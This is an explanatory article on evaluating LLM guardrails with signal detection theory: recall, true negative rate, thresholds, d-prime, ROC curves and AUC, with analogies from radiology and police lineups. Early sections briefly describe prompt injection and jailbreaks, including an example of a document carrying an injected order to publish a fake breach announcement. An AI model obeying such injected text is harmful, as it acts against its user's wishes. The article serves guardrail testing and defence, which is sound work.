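# Comparing LLM guardrails by recall and true negative rate at one threshold: what signal detection theory allows

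## What do recall and true negative rate tell us about a guardrail?

A guardrail is a detector, separate from the main model, that flags or blocks the inputs or outputs of a system built on a large language model (LLM). An input guard screens the user's prompt, or a document or tool result that the application has fetched, before the main model acts on it. An output guard screens the answer before the user sees it. Some guardrails are small classifiers with well under a billion parameters, while others are full language models instructed to judge text instead of answering it. Comparisons between guardrails often use two numbers: recall, the share of bad inputs that a guardrail flags, and true negative rate, the share of benign inputs that it lets through.

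### Prompt injections and harmful requests

What counts as a bad input depends on the guardrail's job. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a detection service, gives the example of a document that contains an order to announce a security breach on the company blog. An assistant asked to summarise that document may publish the post, even though the user never wanted it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the fact that LLMs do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It lists detecting injection attempts as one of several mitigations, along with training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is data.

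A harmful request asks for content or help that a safety policy forbids. The policy that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis wrote for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of asking how to build a pipe bomb. Such requests come from the user and can be worded plainly. Users who expect a refusal may add a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model past its safety rules. People often call jailbreaks prompt injection too, but the developer Simon Willison (2024) objected that the two are different. Vendors group these attacks in different ways. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one filter for both injections and jailbreaks and another for dangerous content, whereas Microsoft separates attacks in the user's prompt from attacks in documents. The same jailbreak can therefore be a bad input in a test for harmful requests or in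 a test for prompt injection.

A guardrail that detects harmful content well may still miss prompt injections, since an injected order to forward an e-mail may contain nothing that a harmful-content policy forbids. In *ToolSafe* (2026), GPT-4o acted as a guard over the tool calls of LLM agents. It caught 96% of the unsafe calls in a test set built on malicious user requests, but only 60% in one built on prompt injections. Other guards in the study showed a similar drop, though the test sets differ in more than the type of attack, so injection may not explain the whole gap.

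Researchers treat both tasks as yes/no detection because the surrounding software has to act on each input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) labels every prompt 0 (benign) or 1 (adversarial) and requires the deployed safeguard to allow or block it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a detector screens every tool output before it enters an agent's context, and the deployment either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human.

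Tests of guardrails are also binary. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* describes a tool that takes a file of examples, each labeled true or false for whether the guardrail should trigger, and compares those labels with what the guardrail did.

Both rates depend on how the test set is labelled. The annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test set for Southeast Asian languages, had a third option, "sensitive", for cases such as a letter to the King of Thailand that criticises the government. Existing guards give only two answers, so *SEA-SafeguardBench* counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Flagging the request for that letter therefore lowers a guard's true negative rate, but it would raise the guard's recall if sensitive prompts counted as harmful.

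### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a test set holds 200 bad prompts and 800 benign ones, and that a guardrail flags 170 of the bad and 40 of the benign. Every prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 170 true positives | 30 false negatives (misses) | 200 |
| **Benign** | 40 false positives (false alarms) | 760 true negatives | 800 |
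| **Total** | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Other names | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | sensitivity, true-positive rate, hit rate | 170 / 200 | 0.85 |
| True negative rate | specificity | 760 / 800 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | false-alarm rate | 40 / 800, or 1 − true negative rate | 0.05 |
| Precision | positive predictive value | 170 / 210 | 0.81 |
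| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 170 / (2 × 170 + 40 + 30) | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and true negative rate | (0.85 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.90 |

Recall uses only the first row and true negative rate only the second. If the tester doubled the number of benign prompts by adding more of the same kind, both would stay about the same. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they depend on the share of bad prompts in the test set. F1 also leaves out the 760 true negatives. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 prompts that the guardrail gets right, is 0.93 here, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 0.80. Balanced accuracy would give that guardrail 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

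Recall and true negative rate have to be read together for a similar reason, because a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall. Some released detectors come close to this. Liu ran JasperLS, a prompt-injection classifier from 2023, on 7,504 benign passages from software documentation, business e-mails and educational web pages. At its default setting it flagged 99.9% of them, so its recall at that setting is worth very little. Several guards in *ToolSafe* had a milder form of the problem. They flagged harmless tool calls when an injection merely appeared in the preceding history, and so had high recall but low F1.

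### Where the yes or no comes from

Most guardrails compute a score for each input, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score indicating a worse input. The guardrail flags input $x$ when its score $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. In one of Liu's examples, a banking tool returns a short confirmation that the user's password has changed, and PIGuard, an injection detector from 2025, gives this harmless message a score of 1.00. If the deployment drops flagged outputs, the task then fails even though there was no attack.

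The small classifiers that Liu tested have a default threshold of 0.5. Other tools let the operator set it. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for its guardrail library, lists a confidence threshold among the required settings and uses 0.7 in its sample configuration. An LLM estimates how likely it is that an agent's action departs from what the user wanted, and the library returns the verdict, the confidence and the threshold. In the sample record, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent calls a weather function. The confidence that something is wrong is 0.1, which is below 0.7, so the library allows the call. With a threshold of 0.1, it would have blocked the call. Some guards have many thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), for example, calibrates one for each category of unsafe content, with separate sets for user queries and model responses.

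Generative guards look different at first, because they write their verdict as a word. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe". To produce that word the model first assigns a raw value, called a logit, to every candidate token (a word or piece of a word). Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the two relevant logits into a score that depends only on the difference between them:

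$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Their system flags the input when this probability reaches the threshold, for which they suggest settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A guard that writes the more likely of the two words uses the same rule with a threshold of 0.5, since $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ exceeds one half exactly when $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ exceeds $z_{\text{safe}}$. So a guard has a threshold even when it offers no setting for it. *TWGuard* (2026) describes LLM-based guardrails as giving discrete answers at a fixed threshold, and recovers a score from the probability of the first token. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the most likely first tokens, so that differences in capitalization or spacing do not distort the result.

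Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba, can't be tuned by moving a threshold on token probabilities, because its output starts with "Safety:" and its first token therefore doesn't indicate the verdict. They say it has only a strict mode, which treats its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats that label as safe. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* scores a Qwen3Guard model by the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and evaluates it over the full range of thresholds. The objection seems to hold only for the first token, since the verdict word comes later in the line and also has a probability.

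Commercial services often give customers less control over the threshold. The Microsoft quickstart for Prompt Shields shows a response with one true-or-false value for the user's prompt and another for each document. Google's Model Armor has three settings, from one that flags only near-certain violations to one that flags any slight indication of a violation, and Google Cloud warns that the most sensitive setting carries a high risk of false positives. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Azure AI Content Safety returns a whole number from 0 to 7, LakeraGuard returns one of five verbal levels, and OpenAI's moderation service returns a continuous score. A customer who receives only true or false cannot move the threshold.

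Default thresholds are largely a matter of convention. *SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the threshold for three guards and found that F1 for two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, was highest near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. A comparison at 0.5 would have understated how well both can perform. F1 for the third, a general-purpose Gemma model with a safety prompt, hardly changed. A guardrail may also be deployed at a different threshold from the one behind its published results. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for prompts in Bangla, uses 0.43 in its reported experiments and has a second profile at 0.35 for deployments that need higher recall.

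### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Raising the threshold can never raise recall or lower the true negative rate. Any input whose score reaches a higher threshold $\tau'$ also reaches the original threshold $\tau$, so the inputs flagged at $\tau'$ are a subset of those flagged at $\tau$. The number of flagged inputs therefore cannot increase among either the bad inputs or the benign ones, and the totals of 200 bad and 800 benign inputs do not change. The same is true of a guard with several thresholds, because raising any one of them can only remove flags.

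This assumes that the scores stay fixed. Retraining the guard or rewriting the policy in its prompt changes the scores, which can improve both rates at once.

Here is the guardrail from the example again, with invented counts for two more thresholds. The middle row repeats the table above.

| Threshold | Bad flagged (of 200) | Benign flagged (of 800) | Recall | True negative rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
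|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 | 96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 144 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.985 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Recall and true negative rate move in opposite directions down the table, as they must. F1 and balanced accuracy can move either way. F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, while balanced accuracy is the same at 0.3 and 0.5, so whether the lower threshold is worse depends on which measure is used.

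A buyer who saw the first and last rows under two brand names would think one product strict and the other lenient, and couldn't tell from the four rates that they are the same detector. Published comparisons also give one pair of rates per product. Artificial Analysis ran a range of guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three open test sets and reduced each answer to a safe or unsafe label. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards are among those compared. The results include a chart of recall against true negative rate, with one point per guardrail, and advice to choose a restrictive or a permissive model according to which error harms the product more.

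A chart of recall and true negative rate directly measures what matters to a buyer who will run a guardrail exactly as Artificial Analysis did, on similar prompts. What it measures is much less clear for a developer who can set the threshold. Signal detection theory, the statistical study of yes/no decisions under uncertainty, treats a detector's ability to tell bad inputs from benign ones as separate from how readily it flags inputs, and a single pair of rates reflects both. Can a table with one pair of rates per guardrail show which product is better as shipped, which detector is better once its threshold can move, or neither?

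## How can one threshold put the weaker detector first?

A guardrail with a high threshold misses attacks that it would have caught at a lower one. It can therefore score worse on recall, balanced accuracy and F1 than a weaker guardrail with a moderate threshold. Signal detection theory shows when this happens, because it describes a detector's ability and its threshold with separate numbers.

### From radar to medical diagnosis

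Signal detection theory began in electronics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage and has to decide whether it is only noise or a signal mixed with noise. They derived the best receiver for making this decision in several cases. Radar operators face a similar choice when a blip appears on a noisy screen.

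Signal detection theory was probably developed after the Second World War, to solve a problem that arose during it. Acoustics Today (2021) places its development in the 1950s, at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a review of the early radar literature, finds no evidence that anyone used the ROC curve, the theory's best-known graph, during the war. The earliest uses it identifies are in American reports from 1953. Popular accounts often date the theory to the war itself. For example, the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, a profile of the psychologist who did much to spread the theory, credits wartime radar experts with the idea.

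Psychologists took up the theory almost immediately. Tanner and Swets applied it to vision in *The human use of information* (1954), and found in two experiments that observers tend towards the decisions that maximise their expected gain. Swets and David Green later extended the work to perception in general and published an influential book on it in 1966.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a puzzle that the theory addresses, in which people had higher thresholds for reporting swear words than neutral ones. The mind might shield people from unpleasant words, so that they perceive them less well. Or people might see the words clearly but hesitate to report them, since a false report of a swear word is embarrassing. Either would lower the rate of correct reports, so we can't tell from that rate alone which is happening.

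Medicine had a similar problem. In 1949 the radiologist Garland reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before calling an image abnormal.

### Two distributions and a cut

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a simplified example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50. The doctor diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above. A pressure between 10 and 40 can come from a healthy or a diseased eye, so the doctor will make some mistakes at any threshold.

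A guardrail's scores can be pictured the same way, with one distribution for benign inputs and another for bad ones. Psychologists usually attribute the spread in a hearing test to noise in the nervous system, which can make the same tone seem louder on one trial than on the next. A small classifier, however, normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so its scores spread out because prompts differ. A blunt injection may score high and a disguised one low, while a harmless question about computer security may score higher than either.

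The simplest version of the theory, the equal-variance Gaussian model, assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. Guardrail scores between 0 and 1 rarely look bell-shaped, but the model still applies if some rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order produces two such curves. This is because which inputs a guardrail flags depends only on the order of their scores. A tester could try rescaling to the difference between two logits, which Wang and Li convert into a probability.

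Suppose we measure the scores in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the two averages. If the averages are a distance d′ apart ("d-prime"), benign inputs have an average score of −d′/2 and bad inputs an average of d′/2. The cut lies at c. The guardrail flags everything above the cut, so

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

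Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. The signs inside the brackets look reversed because we want the share above the cut, and by symmetry the share above x equals the share below −x.

The function z undoes Φ. It takes a share and returns the point below which that share of the standard normal distribution lies. Half of the distribution lies below its average, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84.1% lies below one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.841) = 1, and by symmetry z(0.159) = −1. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV. Applying z to both rates gives

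$$z(\text{recall}) = \tfrac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(\text{false-positive rate}) = -\tfrac{d'}{2} - c$$

If we subtract the second equation from the first, c cancels. If we add them, d′ cancels. So

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\right]$$

The first quantity, d′, is the detector's discriminability. A detector with d′ = 0 flags bad and benign inputs at the same rate, and a larger d′ means less overlap between the distributions. The second, c, is the criterion. It is zero when the cut lies at the midpoint, positive when flagging takes more evidence than that, and negative when it takes less. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c's sign.

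The guardrail in the earlier worked example had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 at a threshold of 0.5. The z values are 1.04 and −1.64, which give a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of 0.3. Across the three thresholds in that example, d′ stays between 2.6 and 2.8 while c goes from −0.1 to 0.8. d′ varies slightly because the invented counts don't exactly fit two bell curves of equal width.

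Giving every guardrail in a comparison the same numerical threshold doesn't make them equally strict, because a product's documented threshold is different from c. A score of 0.5 may lie close to the midpoint for one guardrail and far from it for another. The injection classifier JasperLS flagged 99.9% of Liu's benign passages at the ordinary default of 0.5. If the model holds and JasperLS does no worse than chance, its criterion on those passages was at least three standard deviations below the midpoint.

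### Moving the cut along the ROC curve

When the cut is above every score, the guardrail flags nothing, so recall and false-positive rate are both zero. As the cut moves down through the upper part of the bad distribution, where there are few benign inputs, recall rises much faster than the false-positive rate. Below the midpoint, most of the newly flagged inputs are benign, if the test set holds equal numbers of bad and benign inputs. Once the cut is below every score, both rates are 1.

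A graph of recall against false-positive rate for all positions of the cut is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, explains the name: whoever receives the information can "operate" at any point on the curve by choosing a suitable threshold. In the equal-variance model the curve has a simple formula, which follows from the definition of d′:

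$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(d' + z(\text{false-positive rate})\right)$$

The equation for the curve doesn't include the criterion, c, so d′ fixes the curve and c only determines the detector's position on it. When d′ = 0, the curve is the diagonal from the bottom left of the graph to the top right. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner.

Here are four points on the curve for d′ = 2.

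| Criterion c | Recall | False-positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 0.8 | 0.579 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 0.772 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.651 |

The detectors in the rows with c = 0 and c = 0.8 have the same ability, and either could reproduce the other's results exactly by moving its threshold. But if they were two guardrails in a published comparison, the one with c = 0 would seem to catch far more attacks, and its balanced accuracy would be seven points higher.

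Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test in which people judge whether they have seen a face before. One participant gets 84% right on both old and new faces. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but correctly rejects only 50% of the new ones. These are roughly the rows with c = 0 and c = −1. Both participants have a d′ of 2, but their average scores are 84% and 74%, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first has a better memory.

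Balanced accuracy behaves this way because it is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint, where the two curves cross. Raising the threshold from there misses more of the bad distribution than it clears of the benign one, and lowering it wrongly flags more of the benign distribution than it catches of the bad one. Balanced accuracy therefore penalises a detector for any other threshold, even if the operator has a good reason for choosing it.

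Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening in which a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these to 0.95 and 0.50, so the radiologist finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarms 30 more of every 100 women without cancer. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 to about 0.73, but a clinic might still prefer the lower threshold if it considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm. Guardrail operators may have the opposite preference, since benign inputs usually far outnumber attacks and even a modest false-positive rate can block a lot of legitimate work.

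### The weaker detector comes first

Now suppose that, instead of having equal ability, detector A is better than detector B, with a d′ of 2.2 against 1.8, but A's developers have chosen a strict criterion of 1.2 while B's criterion is at the midpoint. The first two rows below show what a comparison would report. The other two show the results if either detector moved its threshold to match the other's false-positive rate. F1 is for a test set with equal numbers of bad and benign prompts.

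| Detector and setting | c | Recall | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as shipped | 1.2 | 0.460 | 0.989 | 0.725 | 0.626 |
| B as shipped | 0 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| B at A's false-positive rate | 1.4 | 0.309 | 0.989 | 0.649 | 0.468 |
| A at B's false-positive rate | −0.2 | 0.903 | 0.816 | 0.860 | 0.865 |

As shipped, B scores higher than A on recall, balanced accuracy and F1, and lower only on true negative rate. A reader would probably conclude that A flags too little, missing more than half of all attacks, and that B is the better detector overall.

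At equal false-positive rates, the order reverses. On 1,000 bad and 1,000 benign prompts, A as shipped raises about 11 false alarms and catches 460 attacks. Limited to 11 false alarms, B would catch only 309. B as shipped raises 184 false alarms and catches 816 attacks, but A would catch 903 with the same number of false alarms. A catches more attacks at every false-positive rate between 0 and 1 because the formula for the curve adds 2.2 to z(false-positive rate) for A and only 1.8 for B.

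The ranking can reverse without an extreme threshold. If B stays at the midpoint, A falls behind on recall once its criterion exceeds 0.2, on F1 at about 0.5, and on balanced accuracy at about 0.66. At 0.66, A would still catch two thirds of the attacks and let through 96% of the benign prompts, which many developers would consider a sensible setting. Reversing a larger gap in d′ would take a larger difference in strictness, but guardrails with similar d′ can swap ranks after a small adjustment.

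The first two rows are calculated correctly, but they compare the detectors at particular settings, so they don't show which detector is better. Recall, balanced accuracy and F1 all depend on both d′ and c, and the two detectors differ in both. A's d′ is higher by 0.4, but the difference of 1.2 in c outweighs that advantage in all three measures.

Metz describes the same problem with two hypothetical medical tests. One finds 70% of diseased patients with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the other finds 40% with a false-positive rate of 4%. On a population of 200 diseased and 1,000 healthy people, both are right 87% of the time. Metz points out that the two results could lie on a single ROC curve, so that the tests would perform identically at suitable thresholds. They could also lie on separate curves, in which case one test is better. Two points alone can't show which is true. Metz's solution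 is to vary the threshold, then compare either recall at equal false-positive rates or the whole curves.

A developer who takes A's recall of 0.460 as a sign of poor ability may retrain A or replace it with B. Retraining takes time and may not help, and switching to B gives up the better detector. Lowering A's threshold would raise its recall to 0.903 at B's false-positive rate. No threshold would let B match A, because B's distributions overlap more. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the only way to raise the hit rate while reducing false alarms is to reduce that overlap.

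### If the threshold can't move

A buyer could object that none of this matters in practice. Suppose A is a hosted service that, like Prompt Shields, returns only true or false. A will then miss 54% of attacks like those in the test, and the customer cannot benefit from the 0.903 that A could have achieved at another threshold.

This is a good reply, and Metz accepts a version of it: two tests with the same overall accuracy may have different value "as used here", depending on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm. For a buyer choosing between fixed products, the first two rows of the table are the right ones to look at. But B wrongly blocks about 17 times as many benign prompts as A, so the better choice still depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common attacks are.

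The reply applies only while the threshold is fixed. Some services, such as Model Armor, let the customer adjust it, and even in a closed service the vendor can change it in an update without improving the detector. If A's vendor lowered the criterion from 1.2 to 0, its recall would rise from 0.460 to 0.864 and A would lead B on every measure in the table. A buyer who had chosen B for its higher recall would have been right about the products on sale at the time, but wrong to infer that B was better at recognising attacks.

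## Can a formula recover a detector's ability from one point?

Detector B beat detector A on recall, F1 and balanced accuracy only because A had the stricter threshold. A single index of ability, computed from each guardrail's pair of rates, can correct the ranking if the guardrails fit the model behind the index. The formula d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate) comes from the equal-variance model. A and B fit that model by construction, so the formula returns 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B at any threshold, but a real guardrail may not fit it.

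### The curve behind each index

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, proposed a test for any index of this kind. All the operating points that share one value of the index form a curve on the ROC graph. Anyone who ranks by the index therefore treats these points as one detector at different thresholds. If real detectors trace curves of another shape, the index will change as the threshold moves, even though the detector stays the same.

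Take Youden's J, an index from medical testing, which is recall plus true negative rate minus one, or simply recall minus false-positive rate. Holding J at a fixed value k gives

$$\text{recall} = k + \text{false-positive rate}$$

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it implies the same lines and ranks guardrails in the same order as J.

A J of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a line that runs from a recall of 0.6 with no false positives to a recall of 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.4. Swets works out that to produce such a line, some attacks would have to score above every benign input, and some benign inputs below every attack. Scores between these two groups would not help distinguish attacks from benign inputs, so the detector could only guess.

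F1 also implies a straight line. If a test set has r benign prompts for every bad one, holding F1 at a value F gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{2-F}\,\left(1 + r \times \text{false-positive rate}\right)$$

The slope now depends on r, so F1 implies a different curve for the same detector whenever the mix of prompts changes.

Measured curves bend on an ordinary ROC graph instead of following J's line. In a companion paper, *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected examples from experiments on vision, on memory for words and smells, and on pigeons, and from medical imaging, weather forecasting and lie detection. The effect on J can be large. In one of Swets's illustrations, a single detector's J falls from about 0.8 to 0.4 as its false-positive rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.5. The collection predates guardrails, so it isn't proof that their curves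 bend too. But a guardrail's curve would follow J's line only if its middling scores were uninformative, which seems unlikely for a classifier that has learned anything about borderline prompts.

### When the two distributions have different spreads

The curve that d′ implies bends, and it comes much closer to the measured ones. On a plot of z(recall) against z(false-positive rate), it becomes a straight line with a slope of exactly 1. That slope comes from the assumption that benign and bad scores have the same standard deviation, which may not hold for a guardrail. For example, a test set that mixes blunt injections with carefully disguised ones could easily spread the bad scores more widely than the benign ones.

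Suppose both distributions are still normal, with benign scores having an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad scores an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Such a detector would produce the following results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | J | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.748 | 0.59 | 1.67 |
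| 2 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

The formula's estimate of the detector's ability is 50% higher at the highest threshold than at the lowest. If this detector shipped with a threshold of 2, it would rank above a rival whose scores do have equal spreads and a d′ of 1.8. With a threshold of 0 or 1, it would rank below that rival. So differences in strictness can also look like differences in ability when detectors are compared by d′. Here the error favours the strict detector, whereas balanced accuracy favours the one with a moderate threshold.

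To see where the drift comes from, write μ and σ for the average and standard deviation of the bad scores, and t for the threshold. The false-positive rate is Φ(−t) and recall is Φ((μ − t)/σ). Applying z to both and eliminating t gives

$$z(\text{recall}) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\, z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

This line is the detector's z-ROC. Its slope is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the bad ones, which is 1/1.5 or about 0.67 in the example. The difference between the two z values, d′, stays constant only if the slope is 1. With any other slope, raising the threshold by one benign standard deviation changes d′ by one minus the slope, which is 1/3 in the example. In Swets's collection the slopes generally lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

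A tester can't find the slope from a single operating point, because a line of any slope can pass through it. Two points determine a line, but checking whether the z-ROC is straight requires at least three, and Swets suggests four or more. For a guardrail that returns a score, this takes almost no extra work, because the tester can apply several thresholds to the scores from one run. The area under the fitted ROC curve is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)), where a is the intercept and b is the slope of the z-ROC. Swets recommends this kind of index, and for the detector in the table it is 0.87 at every threshold.

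One-point indices with different assumptions can all agree on a ranking and all be wrong, so comparing them won't always expose a doubtful ranking. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Two people, Tim and John, study 1,000 objects and then say whether they recognise each of 2,000, half of them new. Tim answers "old" more readily than John. The first two rows below show their results, and the third shows what Tim would score with a stricter standard. The indices follow from the usual formulas.

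| Person and standard | Recall | False-positive rate | J | d′ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim, lenient | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| John | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.88 | 0.89 |
| Tim, stricter | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.93 |

With the stricter standard, Tim recognises more old objects than John and wrongly accepts fewer new ones. Tim has the better memory, yet John scores better on every index in the first two rows. Brady and colleagues invented the numbers but modelled them on real memory data, in which scores for old items often vary more than scores for new ones.

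A′, in the last column, dates from 1964 and estimates the area under the ROC curve from one point. Like any other index, it implies a particular shape for the ROC curve, although it has a reputation for avoiding assumptions because its formula involves no bell curves. Swets reports that its curves are arcs of an ellipse that meet the edges of the graph away from the corners. A′ therefore implies, as J does, that a detector can catch some attacks with no false alarms.

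d′ also becomes infinite when a guardrail makes no errors of one kind. If it flags none of the benign prompts, for example, its false-positive rate is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flagged prompts and 1 to the total, separately for bad and benign prompts. Suppose a guardrail flags 170 of 200 bad prompts and none of 800 benign ones. The corrected rates are 170.5/201 and 0.5/801, and d′ is about 4.3. If it flagged none of only 80 benign prompts, d′ would be about 3.5. The difference of 0.7 comes entirely from the number of benign prompts tested. The correction makes the calculation possible, but the tester still doesn't know how rare false alarms really are.

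### An AUC made from yes/no verdicts

Testers can avoid depending on one threshold by reporting AUC, the area under the ROC curve, but only if they calculate it from the guardrail's scores. Software for computing AUC will usually also accept yes/no verdicts, coded as 1 and 0, and return a plausible number that still depends on the threshold.

AUC is the chance that a random bad input scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Write h for recall and f for the false-positive rate. When the only scores are 1 and 0, the bad input wins if the guardrail flags it and lets the benign one through, which has probability h(1 − f). The two tie if the guardrail flags both or neither. So

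$$\text{AUC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\right] = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is balanced accuracy. It equals the area under the two straight lines that join the operating point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC graph.

The detector with unequal spreads has a true AUC of 0.87. An "AUC" computed from its verdicts would be 0.70, 0.79 or 0.74, depending on which of the three thresholds the vendor chose. Readers can check a published table for this mistake by averaging each guardrail's recall and true negative rate. If the average matches the reported AUC for every guardrail, the tester almost certainly computed the AUC from verdicts, and the AUC column adds no information beyond the two rates.

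### Police lineups and the ratio that ranked them

For decades, psychologists who study eyewitnesses ranked two lineup procedures by a one-point index, and police forces acted on the result. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees photographs of the suspect and several innocent fillers together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees the photographs one at a time and decides on each. Experimenters show people a staged crime and then a lineup containing fillers and either the culprit or an innocent suspect. They measure how often witnesses pick the culprit (the correct identification rate) and how often they pick the innocent suspect (the false identification rate).

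Wixted, in *From the Pigeon Lab to the Courtroom*, gives the averages from a 2011 review of these experiments:

| Lineup | Correct identification rate | False identification rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 0.44 | 0.15 | 2.93 |

Researchers called the last column the diagnosticity ratio and concluded that sequential lineups were better. By 2013, about 30% of the American law enforcement agencies that used photo lineups had adopted sequential ones.

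The ratio fails Swets's test because holding it constant gives a straight line through the bottom left corner of the ROC graph, and measured curves look nothing like that. For an equal-variance detector with a d′ of 2, the ratio rises from about 2 at a criterion of −1 to about 50 at a criterion of 1.5. It therefore goes up when witnesses are more reluctant to choose, as they often were with sequential lineups in the experiments. Precision has the same weakness as a measure of a guardrail's ability, because on a given test set it depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate.

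Using another one-point index would not have changed the verdict. Calculated from the same averages, J is 0.24 for simultaneous lineups and 0.29 for sequential ones. Even d′ is higher for sequential lineups, at about 0.89 compared with 0.63, if we treat a lineup as a plain yes/no test.

The first ROC study of lineups, by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), used witnesses' confidence ratings to obtain several points for each procedure. Counting every identification gives the most lenient point, and discarding low-confidence ones gives a stricter point. Simultaneous lineups had the higher curve. According to Wixted, who is a party to the dispute, all the later ROC studies also favored simultaneous lineups, though not always significantly. In 2014 a committee of the US National Research Council judged ROC analysis an improvement over a single ratio. The committee also worried that "high confidence"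 may mean different things to different witnesses, and asked for research into better methods.

Critics replied that a lineup isn't a yes/no test. A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the whole lineup, and the last two responses may be evidence that the suspect is innocent. Wells and colleagues (2015) argue in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information that is critical for both theoretical understanding and applied purposes* that reducing the three responses to two hides this evidence, and that the resulting curve neither measures underlying discriminability nor controls for response bias. They prefer to calculate how strongly each response indicates guilt or innocence at each level of confidence.

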